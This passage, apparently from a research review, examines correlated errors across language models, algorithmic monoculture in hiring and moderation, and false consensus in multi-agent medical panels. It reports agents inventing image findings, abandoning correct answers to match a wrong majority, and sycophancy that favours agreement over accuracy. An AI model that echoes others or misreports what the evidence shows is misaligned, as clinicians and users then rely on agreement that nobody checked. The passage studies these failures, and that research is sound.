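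*Monocultural Biases* cites a 2025 study that found this kind of tuning makes models' outputs much more alike. But similar outputs don't necessarily mean similar mistakes, and researchers can easily overstate the similarity. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that language models write almost identically. The original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which was a weak test because answers to the same question naturally resemble each other. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter comparison and still found some similarity.

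Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found a more direct link between how models write and the errors they make. They collected the replies of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file-compression program. Two replies that compress better together than apart share patterns, even if they say different things. They removed the effects of the replies' length and of which characters they contained, then compared the results with the models' mistakes on ten unrelated tests.

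On all ten tests, models whose writing differed more tended to share fewer wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22. These results don't show whether shared writing habits come from tuning, training text or something else.

### Convergence as models improve

Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they still make appear to overlap more than those of weaker models.

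Goel and colleagues measured this with a score called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of a set of four-option questions. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong option in a third of those joint errors, or 1.3% of all questions. They would therefore agree on 65.3% of the questions by chance, and the most they could exceed that by is 34.7 percentage points. If they actually agree on 80%, they exceed chance by 14.7 points, and their score is 14.7 ÷ 34.7, or 0.42.

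A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option. Two models that both rate option A only slightly more probable than the others therefore count as less alike than two that both assign it a probability near 1.

The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models were more alike on both test collections. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so question difficulty probably does not explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions.

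Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they estimated how much each feature of a pair adds to its rate of identical wrong answers, in percentage points:

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture (the underlying design of the model) | +7.6 | Not tested |
| Both models one standard deviation above average accuracy | +5.0 | +13.5 |

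On Helm, agreement on errors rose far more with high accuracy than with a shared developer. In a smaller test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. More accurate models again agreed more on their errors, but the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

Faulty answer keys could account for part of this trend. If a key is wrong, two excellent models will both give the true answer and appear to share an error. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their supposed mistakes. The Colombian study also found that its models grouped by ability rather than by company, but it measured how often they chose the same option, whether right or wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of the questions, so high accuracy alone explains some of that grouping.

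The overlap matters when one model checks another, as in a moderation chain. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine tended to give higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions.

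Choosing models from different families seems to help less than buyers might hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families by reading the models' internal activity for signs that they took a claim to be true. The average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. But two models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time if they came from the same family and 8.9% of the time if they didn't. With another method of reading the activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The formula for joint errors implies that this can happen when the model from another family is less accurate, because its extra errors can cancel out the benefit of its being different. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had 15 small models estimate rough quantities, found no detectable difference between same-family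 pairs and other pairs.

### Many institutions, one system

If two hospitals buy the same diagnostic software, a patient who gets a second opinion at the other hospital may hear the same thing again. Researchers call the widespread use of one system, or of very similar ones, algorithmic monoculture, and most of their work on it concerns hiring.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) summarises an influential model that Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published in 2021. Two firms hire one candidate each, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a more accurate public one. Under plausible assumptions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms prefer the public algorithm, even though their two hires would be better on average if each firm used its own. This is because an error in the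 public algorithm affects both firms, and two separate algorithms provide more information between them. Hospitals could face a similar problem if each one sensibly bought the most accurate product.

According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a measure in 2022 of the extent to which separate systems reject the same people, focusing on systems that share a component, such as an underlying model. In 2023, Connor Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems for text, images and speech and found that some people were misjudged by every system available. Improvements to individual systems rarely helped those people. They also studied models that classify skin conditions, whose shared failures differed by race in ways that human readers' failures did not.

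The best evidence from real decisions comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and an algorithm uses their results to determine whether to recommend them. The vendor used 555 algorithms for 1,746 positions, so many positions shared one. Even the different algorithms rely on much of the same data, because twelve of the games are the same everywhere and the vendor reuses an applicant's results for 330 days. An applicant who plays badly one day can therefore have those results count against them at every employer that uses the games during that period.

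Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The average position turned down 41.8% of applicants, so four independent decisions at that rate would have rejected only about 3% of people every time. The researchers also calculated a baseline from each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed share of people rejected every time was higher than that baseline for every number of applications. They then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's algorithms and found that each person was recommended by at least 52 of them. Even so, an applicant might have to try 25 positions to be almost certain of one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

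These figures do not show that the rejections were mistakes. Some applicants are less suited to many jobs, so separate, accurate systems would also reject the same people more often than expected by chance. The researchers found no excess of repeated rejections in an earlier experiment with 108 large American firms, but that experiment used invented résumés designed to be equally appealing. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a shared vendor from real differences between applicants.

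Hedden and Raghavan also object that if the number of jobs is fixed, a common algorithm changes who goes without work but not how many people do. This is a strong objection for hiring, but it does not apply to diagnosis or moderation. The number of correct diagnoses is not fixed, so when every hospital misses one patient's tuberculosis, no other patient gains a diagnosis. Likewise, a platform that wrongly removes one post does not have to leave another up.

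### Shared databases of file fingerprints

Platforms can also import each other's judgments directly. They put fingerprints, or hashes, of prohibited files in a shared database and compare new uploads with it. A hash is a short code computed from an image or video, so platforms can recognise a known file without sharing copies of it. Some databases cover images of child sexual abuse. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, runs another for terrorist and violent extremist material.

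Suppose a human rights group posts a video of an execution as evidence of a war crime. A moderator at one platform mistakes it for propaganda and adds its fingerprint to a shared database. A newspaper then uploads the same video to three other platforms, whose software matches the fingerprint and removes the video. Four platforms now appear to agree that the video is propaganda, but only one has assessed it.

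Many systems use fingerprints that still match after small changes to a file, because people who spread prohibited material often crop or compress it. As a result, a video may still match after a newspaper adds its logo. The fingerprint does not record the article around the video or the reason for posting it. This matters less for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal in almost any setting, than for footage of violence, which can be posted as propaganda or as evidence.

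Members of the counter-terrorism forum decide for themselves how to handle a match and do not have to remove the file. A platform that has a person review matches may catch a wrong label. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often wrong labels spread, because a fingerprint does not reveal the file it came from.

### Whether a common system is easier to fix

A common system also has the advantage that one correction can reach everyone. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend on a single algorithm than when they depend on many interacting ones. A hospital software vendor that learned its model was mistaking tuberculosis for cancer could send a better version to every customer. If ten vendors' models made the same mistake, each vendor would have to find and fix it.

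The hiring records offer a partial test of this argument. The vendor tried to remove bias from every algorithm it built, and its overall results looked acceptable, but substantial bias remained in some positions. Overall, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators generally start to worry when the ratio falls below 0.8. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and unlikely to be due to chance. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

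The same study also supports Hedden and Raghavan's argument about detection. The researchers could find the problem because one company held comparable records from 156 employers and could rerun its algorithms on request. If each employer had used a different vendor, nobody would have had all those records. The case is an imperfect test of their argument, since the vendor had hundreds of algorithms to correct rather than one.

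A common fix also depends on someone noticing the error. When every hospital uses the same model, no other system gives a different answer that might prompt a second look. Later evidence may still expose a wrong diagnosis, but a moderation vendor that thinks its definition of hate speech is right has no reason to change it.

Even a quick correction may not undo the harm. If the platform that mislabelled the execution video deletes the video's fingerprint, new uploads will stop matching on other platforms that update their copies of the database. But the posts already removed will stay down unless each platform has recorded which removals came from that fingerprint and restores them.

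## How discussion between AI agents produces false consensus

Models can make the same error without seeing each other's answers, but discussion can also lead them to agree on a wrong answer. A panel can start with several answers, including the right one, and end up unanimously choosing a wrong one. This is a false consensus, meaning agreement on a conclusion that the evidence in the case does not support. A doctor who reads only the final report may not know that the agents disagreed.

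### One case from first reading to final answer

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a question from PathVQA, a public set of questions about pathology images. The question is whether a picture shows the petrous part of the temporal bone, a dense ridge at the base of the skull. The correct answer is yes. The AI panel used a design called Multi-Agent Conversation, in which several agents answer as general medical experts and a supervisor checks whether they agree. If they don't, they debate again. Every agent ran on the same model, Qwen-3VL.

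1. **First reading.** One agent answered yes, but it described the scene as a "surgical exposure" and mistook a white specimen label for a surgical clamp. The picture was taken after death, and nobody was operating.
2. **Exchange.** The false description entered the conversation that the agents read before answering again. None of them corrected it, and the later discussion built on the idea of an operation.
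3. **Synthesis.** The supervisor's task was to look for agreement, and the agents now agreed.
4. **Final answer.** The panel unanimously answered no.

A test that scored only the first agent's answer would have marked it correct and missed the false observation. The log does not prove that this observation caused the agents to change their answer. Rerunning the panel with the description corrected would help show whether it did.

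A language model bases its reply on everything in its input. In the first round, the input is the question and the image, and in later rounds it also includes what the other agents wrote, often in confident prose. The sentence "a surgical clamp is visible" looks the same whether its writer examined the picture or copied the claim from another agent, so three agents that mention the clamp may be reporting only one observation. Zhu and colleagues observe that it becomes harder to see where a claim came from as the claim passes between agents, so later agents may respond to the accumulated conversation instead of the original evidence.

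Agents are especially prone to false consensus when they judge images. An agent can check a laboratory value by finding the number in the record, but it has to interpret an image itself, and it can skip that work by relying on an existing description. Moderation chains could have the same weakness. If the first moderator wrongly notes that a woman's post about going to Pride attacks gay people, the second may start from the note rather than from the post.

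### An audit of 14,400 cases

Zhu and colleagues tested six published panel designs, including Multi-Agent Conversation, to find out how often such failures occur. In ColaCare and MedAgents, one agent drafts a joint conclusion and the rest review it, for several rounds if necessary. MDAgents gives easy questions to a single agent and harder ones to a group of specialists or a series of teams. In HealthcareAgent, safety reviewers check a first analysis. In ReConcile, the agents hold a round-table discussion and then vote, with each agent's vote weighted by its stated confidence.

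The researchers collected 3,600 logs of panels at work. They had GPT-5.2 describe the errors in 720 of these logs, and two clinical experts merged its descriptions into a list of ten failures. Two experts then independently read 360 more logs and found no failures missing from the list.

For the main audit, the panels answered multiple-choice questions from six datasets. Three contain text (medical licensing questions, research abstracts and advanced clinical exams), and three contain pathology or radiology images. The researchers took 100 questions from each dataset and ran every panel design on four different models, for a total of 14,400 cases. All the agents in a panel used the same model. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read their messages at fixed points and recorded failures without taking part in the discussion.

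| Stage | Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | An agent reports a finding that the case does not support | 16.63% |
| Reading the case | An agent ignores the image or does not address the question | 4.59% |
| Discussion | An agent's assigned specialty does not suit the question | 22.71% |
| Discussion | An agent gives only generic reasoning despite its specialist role | 42.73% |
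| Discussion | An agent repeats earlier views without adding anything | 98.42% |
| Discussion | An agent leaves contradictory claims unresolved | 9.33% |
| Final answer | A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% |
| Final answer | The deciding agent relies on a role label instead of evidence | 28.76% |
| Final answer | The deciding agent treats incompatible reasons as agreement | 5.48% |
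| Final answer | The deciding agent reverses itself without new information | 18.53% |

One case can contain several failures, so adding the rates does not give an overall failure rate. Some rates cover only part of the audit. For example, the last row is based on the 545 cases in which a deciding agent gave conclusions in more than one round.

The auditor counted repetition towards the 98% figure even when the repeated answer was right. If three agents correctly recognise a harmless cyst, for example, they may have little to add. The figure suggests that agreement in a later round seldom comes from a fresh check of the evidence, but it does not mean that nearly every discussion went wrong.

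In one case, three agents repeated a mistake instead of correcting it. They were asked whether an ultrasound scan makes it easier to insert a tube into a large vein in the neck. In the study they had to read, the scan helped 52 patients with one type of vein but made no difference to the other 188, so the reference answer was "maybe". All three agents answered yes, based on the smaller group. When the agent playing a radiologist reviewed the joint conclusion, it repeated the result for that group and added general remarks about good practice.

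Agents invented findings in 15% to 23% of first readings in the three image datasets, compared with 2% to 4% in the text datasets.

### How a correct minority loses

In one case from VQA-RAD, a set of radiology images, AI agents had to judge whether the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were enlarged. The agent playing a radiologist correctly said they were and noted possible pressure on the surrounding tissue. Two other agents, playing a cardiologist and a specialist in internal medicine, called the ventricles normal. The agent that combined their views noted the disagreement and acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant. But without checking the scan again, it chose "normal" because two of the three agents had done so.

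Following the radiologist agent would have given the right answer here, but its title was not a good reason to trust it, because all three agents ran on the same model, GLM-4.6V. In another case, involving a pelvic CT scan, the deciding agent did follow the agent labelled as a radiologist over two other specialists. An agent can reach the right answer by counting votes or deferring to a title, but neither method involves looking at the scan.

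The 5.11% rate for overriding a correct minority is low partly because most panels had no correct minority to override. In the second and third rounds, where disagreement was more common, the rate was 17% to 19%. The rate also excludes panels that were unanimously wrong from the start.

One such panel considered an infant who was well at birth but developed vomiting, seizures and jaundice after starting baby foods. Agents playing three kinds of specialist diagnosed galactosaemia, an inability to process a sugar that comes from milk. A baby with that disease would normally fall ill on milk, before starting other foods. The timing pointed to hereditary fructose intolerance, which involves a sugar found in fruit. The deciding agent overlooked the timing and cited the agreement of "all three specialists" as support. The discussion made an existing error look better supported.

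Agents can also choose the same answer for reasons that cannot all be true. Three agents gave the same wrong answer to a question about how oesophageal cancer spreads, but they used incompatible rules for classifying the lymph nodes. The deciding agent called the conflict a difference in terminology.

### Panels compared with a single model

Zhu and colleagues also compared each panel with its own model working alone, in 144 comparisons that nearly all used 100 questions. The panel scored higher in 57, the same in 17 and lower in 70. On average, panels scored about 0.4 percentage points lower than single models.

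Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, but some patterns were consistent across designs. Gemini 3 Flash answered 69% of the VQA-RAD questions correctly on its own and between 72% and 79% in the six panels. GPT-5.2 did worse in panels on the research abstracts, scoring between 67% and 72%, compared with 77% alone. Panels did relatively well on the advanced clinical exams, where they beat the single model in 13 of 24 comparisons and lost in six. On the pathology images, they lost in 17 of 24.

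These comparisons measure the whole panel, including its instructions and the extra computation, so they cannot isolate the effect of discussion. Isolating it requires comparing the agents' votes before and after they talk.

### How far to trust the audit

Some failures became more common as discussions went on. The deciding agent relied on role labels in 35% of first syntheses, 63% of second and 69% of third. This may mean that discussion gradually replaces evidence. However, the auditor checked 4,802 syntheses in the first round, 310 in the second and 96 in the third. Most panels had settled on an answer by then, so the later figures come largely from cases that were still undecided and probably harder.

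About half the syntheses in every round involved images, so a shift towards image questions does not explain the increase. The rate also rose within MedAgents alone, from 42% to 70% and then 72%, so differences between panel designs cannot fully explain it either. Researchers would need to follow the same cases from the first round to the last to separate the effect of discussion from the difficulty of the cases.

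The auditor also made mistakes, and it tended to report too many failures. Medical experts reviewed 400 of its decisions, 200 that reported a failure and 200 that did not. They confirmed 152 of the reported failures and found only six that the auditor had missed. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of reported failures that were real with the share of real failures that it found, was 0.845 out of a possible 1.

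The experts confirmed 13 of 20 reports of reliance on role labels. If the same proportion held across the audit, the true rate would be about 19% rather than 29%. But 20 reports are too few for a precise correction, and the experts agreed only moderately with each other about this failure.

Another concern is that Gemini 3 Flash audited its own readings as well as those of the other models. It recorded unsupported findings in 3.6% of its own first readings of images, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.2, 21.9% for GLM-4.6V and 40.2% for Qwen-3VL. Gemini may invent fewer findings, but it may also have missed some of its own misreadings, since it scored 69% alone on VQA-RAD, compared with 82% for GLM-4.6V.

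Finally, the cases are benchmark questions with fixed options. No agent could examine a patient, order a test or wait to see how an illness developed. These designs may fail more or less often in a hospital than they did on the benchmark questions.

### Giving way to the majority

Controlled experiments can test more directly whether agents abandon correct answers because others disagree. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions about science, logic and the lengths of lines. Each model saw that seven other participants had all chosen the same wrong answer. The models switched from their own answer to the majority's 13.3% of the time.

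The rate at which the model followed a wrong majority rose to 16.7% when the researchers told it that the majority belonged to its own group, and fell to 7.6% when they told it that the majority belonged to another. The groups were AI systems and humans, different model families, or "blue" and "green". Even with the meaningless colours, the model followed a wrong majority 16.4% of the time if the majority shared its colour and 4.2% if it did not.

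Soffer and colleagues used only wrong majorities, so a model could get the lower rate by ignoring outsiders, without checking the answers more carefully. Such a model might ignore a correct majority of outsiders just as readily.

Adding one participant who gave the right answer did not reliably reduce conformity either. In psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments on people, one such ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Among the models, an ally from the same group as the majority made no clear difference. Conformity rose to 21.4% when the majority came from the model's own group and the ally came from the other group. So a devil's advocate on a panel may have little influence even when it is right.

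Larger effects appear when agents exchange reasons over several rounds. Bertalanič and Fortuna (*The Cost of Consensus*, 2026) had ten copies of one small model debate difficult mathematics and science questions, and repeated this with three different models. In the most extreme setup, agents adopted the group's most common answer 85.5% of the time. The rate was high even when agents saw the answers of only two others.

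Switching to the most common answer can be sensible, because it is often right. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore compared the debates with a version in which each agent reconsidered its answer without seeing the others' answers. Debate was never more accurate than this version, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text. In the worst setup, the share of questions that at least one agent had answered correctly was 32 percentage points higher than the share that the vote got right.

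These results apply to small models without assigned roles. The agents also saw only short extracts of each other's reasoning, which may have made mistakes harder to find.

Agents may give way partly because tuning with human feedback can make a model sycophantic, favouring agreement over accuracy. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) measured how often agents abandoned correct answers during a disagreement, and found that they often echoed others without giving a substantial reason. Adding an agent as judge did not reliably solve the problem. More sycophantic judges tended to let more disagreements end in a wrong answer, with a correlation of 0.64.

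Repetition can change agents' answers and raise their confidence. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which seven agents discussed a claim about spiders approaching people. At first, four of them correctly rejected it, and all seven were only 55% to 63% confident. The others suggested that spiders might approach people in search of shelter. After three rounds of hearing this explanation, the group accepted the claim. One agent went from rejecting it with 63% confidence to accepting it with 80%, although nobody had supplied new evidence. This is one illustrative case from a closely connected group, so it cannot show how often such reversals happen.

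Developers' instructions can also cause conformity. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), four-fifths of the agents received a private belief that opposed a policy, along with an instruction to share their thoughts "while fitting in". Between 55% and 65% conformed, and the rate did not rise steadily as the group grew from 10 agents to 40. The experiment partly measures obedience to the instruction, but a developer who tells a diagnostic panel to work towards a consensus may get a similar result.

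### When silence looks like agreement

A panel may also stop before any real discussion. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, call this "silent agreement" and propose an agent that deliberately dissents. They tested MedAgents and MDAgents on hard questions from two of the text datasets that Zhu and colleagues used. The panels answered 61% to 89% of questions without meaningful critique, depending on the design and dataset.

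Wang and colleagues attribute most of the panels' wrong answers to this silence, but their figures support that conclusion less strongly than the researchers suggest. On the licensing questions, MedAgents agreed silently on 64.0% of all questions and on 61.9% of those it got wrong, so silence was about as common among the errors as overall. For MDAgents, silence was more common among the errors, at 68.1% compared with 61.0% overall. The researchers found a statistically significant link between silence and accuracy for both designs, but this does not show that more discussion would have corrected the errors.

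### Group bias without individual bias

Interaction can also give a group a bias that its members do not have on their own. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (*Science Advances*, 2025). They repeatedly paired agents and had each choose a name from a list. A pair gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet the whole population came to use one name. In some experiments, the population favoured a particular name even though agents choosing for the first time showed no preference.

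In a hypothetical case of false consensus, two AI moderators judge ambiguous posts, and each would remove half of them if it worked alone. They initially disagree on half the posts and discuss those until they agree. If the agent that first chose to keep the post switches to removal in 70% of the disagreements, the pair removes 25% of all posts without discussion and another 35% after it. The total is 60%, although neither agent favors removal on its own. If this happened only with posts in one dialect, the pair would be biased against speakers of that dialect, and testing each agent separately would not reveal the bias.

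Zhu and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in diagnosis. Some agents that made the final decision reported any abnormality another agent had claimed, so one unsupported claim could overturn a well-argued majority view that the patient was healthy. This would push a panel towards false positives.

The naming experiment is only indirect evidence about diagnosis or moderation. Its agents were rewarded for matching each other and had no right answer to find, and their biases concerned arbitrary names rather than groups of people. But some panel designs create a similar pressure to agree. ColaCare, for instance, continues the discussion until every reviewer agrees or it reaches a limit on rounds.

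### When discussion corrects errors

Discussion improves a panel's answers if it changes more wrong answers to right ones than right ones to wrong. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested this by comparing three agents' majority votes before and after two rounds of debate. They used GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, in ten combinations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after debate for five of these combinations.

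| Members | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One of each model | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

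Debate lowered the score of all ten combinations on common-sense questions. It raised three of the ten scores in general knowledge and six in mathematics. Each test used samples of 100 questions and five runs, so many of the changes are within the margin of error, and these models are now old. But the pattern suggests that discussion helps more when agents can check an argument step by step, as in arithmetic, than when they may have only competing impressions to compare, as on common-sense questions.

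A strong member can also help a mixed group. With one GPT-4o-mini and two Llama agents, the mathematics score rose from 88.4% in a vote before debate to 92.8% after it, perhaps because the stronger model persuaded the weaker ones. This was still slightly below the 93.2% that GPT-4o-mini scored on its own. In general knowledge, the same group reached only 68.0% after debate, compared with 82.6% for GPT-4o-mini alone.

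Panels of more capable agents still reject correct answers that one of their members gives. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies answer 1,754 questions independently and then debate them for two rounds. The agents had different roles and had to declare whether they had changed their answer and why. After the debate they were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of these (25.5%). The majority was right more often than the dissenter, but following it left the panel's accuracy ten percentage points lower than if it had always picked a correct answer when one was available. Letting another language model overrule the majority made the results worse. He and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Choi, which found no significant difference in accuracy between debate and independent answers when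 the answers were combined in the same way.

The number of participants may matter too. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* found that debates among three agents without a judge were more accurate than debates between two, and that fewer of their disagreements ended in wrong answers. Soffer and colleagues found that having agents reason before they answered reduced conformity to a wrong majority without group labels from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group labels.

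In the medical audit, one successful correction came from an agent that went back to the evidence. The question was whether working in a helicopter makes it harder to place a breathing tube. In ReConcile, an agent first answered no because the study had found no statistically significant difference in success rates. During the review, it noted that 30 attempts were too few to dismiss two cases where the tube had gone into the oesophagus, and that speed mattered as well as success. It changed its answer to yes, and the panel reached the correct conclusion.

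Panels that can ask for more information have another way to correct a false consensus. In the hand-sanitiser case, Microsoft's panel questioned the patient and ordered a blood test, so its diagnosis no longer depended only on what its members had told each other. Panels that answer a fixed question cannot gather new information. They can look at the scan or record again, but the audit suggests they seldom do.

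## Wrong and biased diagnoses shared by medical models

Researchers have measured how often medical models make the same mistake when they vote without discussion, and which mistakes voting removes. They have also tested whether different models change their advice in the same way when only the patient's race, sex or income changes.

### Three-model votes on radiology questions

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models from seven families. The questions describe the scans in words, so the models did not have to read images. They also formed four panels of three models, took each panel's majority answer, and counted "synchronized failures", questions on which all three members chose the same wrong option.

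Synchronized failure averaged 5.9% when the models answered from memory and 6.5% with standard retrieval, in which a search program adds passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. Both rates are far above chance. If three models each erred independently on 20% of four-option questions and picked their wrong options at random, all three would choose the same wrong option on about 0.09% of questions.

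The table shows the results as numbers of questions out of 200.

| Panel | Wrong, from memory | Of these, unanimous | Wrong, with retrieval | Of these, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models | 27 | 9 | 28 | 11 |
| Large Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models | 29 | 14 | 26 | 18 |
| Three sizes of Qwen | 40 | 15 | 35 | 11 |
| Small Llama, mid-sized Qwen, large Mistral | 40 | 9 | 27 | 12 |

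Across the four panels, retrieval reduced the number of wrong answers from 136 to 116, but the number of unanimous wrong answers rose from 47 (35%) to 52 (45%). All three members of a panel read the same retrieved passages, so a misleading passage could have led them to the same option. However, an increase of five is small enough to be due to chance.

Mixing model families did not reliably protect against shared failures. Without retrieval, the three large models, which came from different developers, failed together about as often as the three Qwen models, and with retrieval they did so more often.

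On average, the panels were also slightly less accurate than their best member and made slightly more dangerous errors. But they beat the average of all 34 models, so a panel could help a hospital that does not know which model is best. With only 200 questions, each panel's accuracy has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the small differences between a panel and its best member are weak evidence that either is better.

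Wind and colleagues say that panels introduce synchronized failure as a new type of error. This is slightly misleading, because each model would have given the same wrong answer on its own. The vote only makes that answer look better supported, since a doctor sees three models agreeing instead of one model's opinion.

The earlier study *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* found similar overlap in general medicine. It tested 16 models, all now old, on 874 questions from Polish medical licensing exams. The correlation between two models' results ranged from 0.39 to 0.58, but the correlation between models' and human candidates' results was only 0.09 to 0.13. The questions that several models get wrong are therefore often not the ones that people find hard, so a doctor may not recognise which cases a panel is at risk of getting wrong.

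### Dangerous errors and misplaced confidence

A radiologist labelled each of the test's 865 answer options as high-risk or not, based on whether acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement. The 34 models chose a wrong, high-risk option 12.0% of the time when answering from memory.

These dangerous errors were concentrated in a few questions. On 15 of the 200 questions (7.5%), more than half of the models chose a high-risk answer, and those 15 questions account for about 46% of all the dangerous errors. The models did worst on a question about a diagnosis in children's brain imaging. All 34 got it wrong, and 33 of them chose a high-risk answer.

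When all 34 models reject the reference answer, that answer or the question may be faulty. The danger labels are also uncertain. A second radiologist labelled every option without seeing the first radiologist's labels, and the two agreed on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels, mainly because the second radiologist called more options high-risk. The share of errors counted as dangerous therefore depends heavily on who assigns the labels. The synchronized failure rates are unaffected because they count all wrong answers equally.

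Wind and colleagues found that medical models were often confident in their dangerous errors. They asked each model the same question repeatedly and measured its confidence by how consistently it gave the same answer, with 100% meaning that it chose the same option every time. Without outside evidence, confidence averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on dangerous errors. About two-thirds of the dangerous errors came with confidence of at least 80%, so a hospital that sent only answers below 80% confidence to a doctor would have missed most of them. More accurate models were, if anything, more confident in their mistakes.

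Repeated sampling did not correct many errors either. For eight of the models, the researchers took a majority vote among a model's own answers, usually 20 per question. This raised average accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0% and reduced dangerous errors from 9.4% to 9.1%. When a model consistently misreads a case, the majority vote is usually wrong too, even if a few of the answers are correct.

### How much better evidence could help

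The models improved most when they received a short explanation written by a radiologist. Average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%, and dangerous errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. All 34 models became more accurate.

A hospital could not simply adopt this method, because the radiologist knew the correct option and wrote about 34 words on why it was right, without naming its letter. With a real patient, anyone who could write such a note would already know the diagnosis and would not need the panel. The 94.1% accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and a rough measure of how well these models can use short, accurate evidence that points to the answer.

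Evidence that a hospital could actually obtain helped much less:

| Evidence given to the models | Average accuracy | Dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| Retrieval in several steps, with a written summary | 78.1% | 10.3% |
| As much retrieved text as the model can read | 74.0% | 10.6% |
| Radiologist's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| Radiologist's explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% |

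Multi-step retrieval was more accurate than standard retrieval, but it made dangerous errors with high confidence more often, in 8.0% of answers compared with 5.7%. A well-organised summary with a wrong conclusion may influence a model more than a loose collection of passages.

Wind and colleagues conclude that hospitals should pay more attention to evidence than to the choice of model. In their analysis, the type of evidence explained 43% of the variation in accuracy, while the model family explained 9%. But by far the largest gains came from the two of the six evidence types that contained the radiologist's explanation. The methods that are practical for hospitals improved accuracy by 0.5 to 4.6 percentage points, whereas model families differed by about 18 points when they answered from memory. For a hospital choosing between systems it can buy, the model may matter at least as much as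 the retrieval method.

### Voting on chest X-rays

The evidence for combining models is better when the models read images. In their HalluCXR study, Wang and Li found that some pairs of models made largely different mistakes, so they tested whether a panel of six models could filter out individual models' errors. They varied how many models had to report a finding, such as fluid around the lungs, before the panel accepted it.

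In the table, a finding is invented if the panel reports it when it is absent, and missed if the panel does not report it when it is present. The study does not list the first row, but it can be calculated from the study's other figures, because the rates at the six thresholds add up to the average number of models that report a finding.

| Rule for accepting a finding | Absent findings invented | Present findings missed |
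|---|---|---|
| One average model alone | 9.0% | 55.7% |
| At least one of six models | 32.9% | 12.4% |
| At least two | 14.9% | 30.0% |
| At least three | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| At least four | 0.8% | 72.7% |
| All six | 0.0% | 85.1% |
| Vote weighted by how well each model judges its own accuracy | 9.9% | 35.8% |

Wang and Li report that weighted voting reduced invented findings by up to 84.8% compared with accepting every finding from any of the six models, which is a very lenient baseline. Compared with an average single model, a panel that required three votes produced about 40% fewer invented findings and missed slightly fewer real ones.

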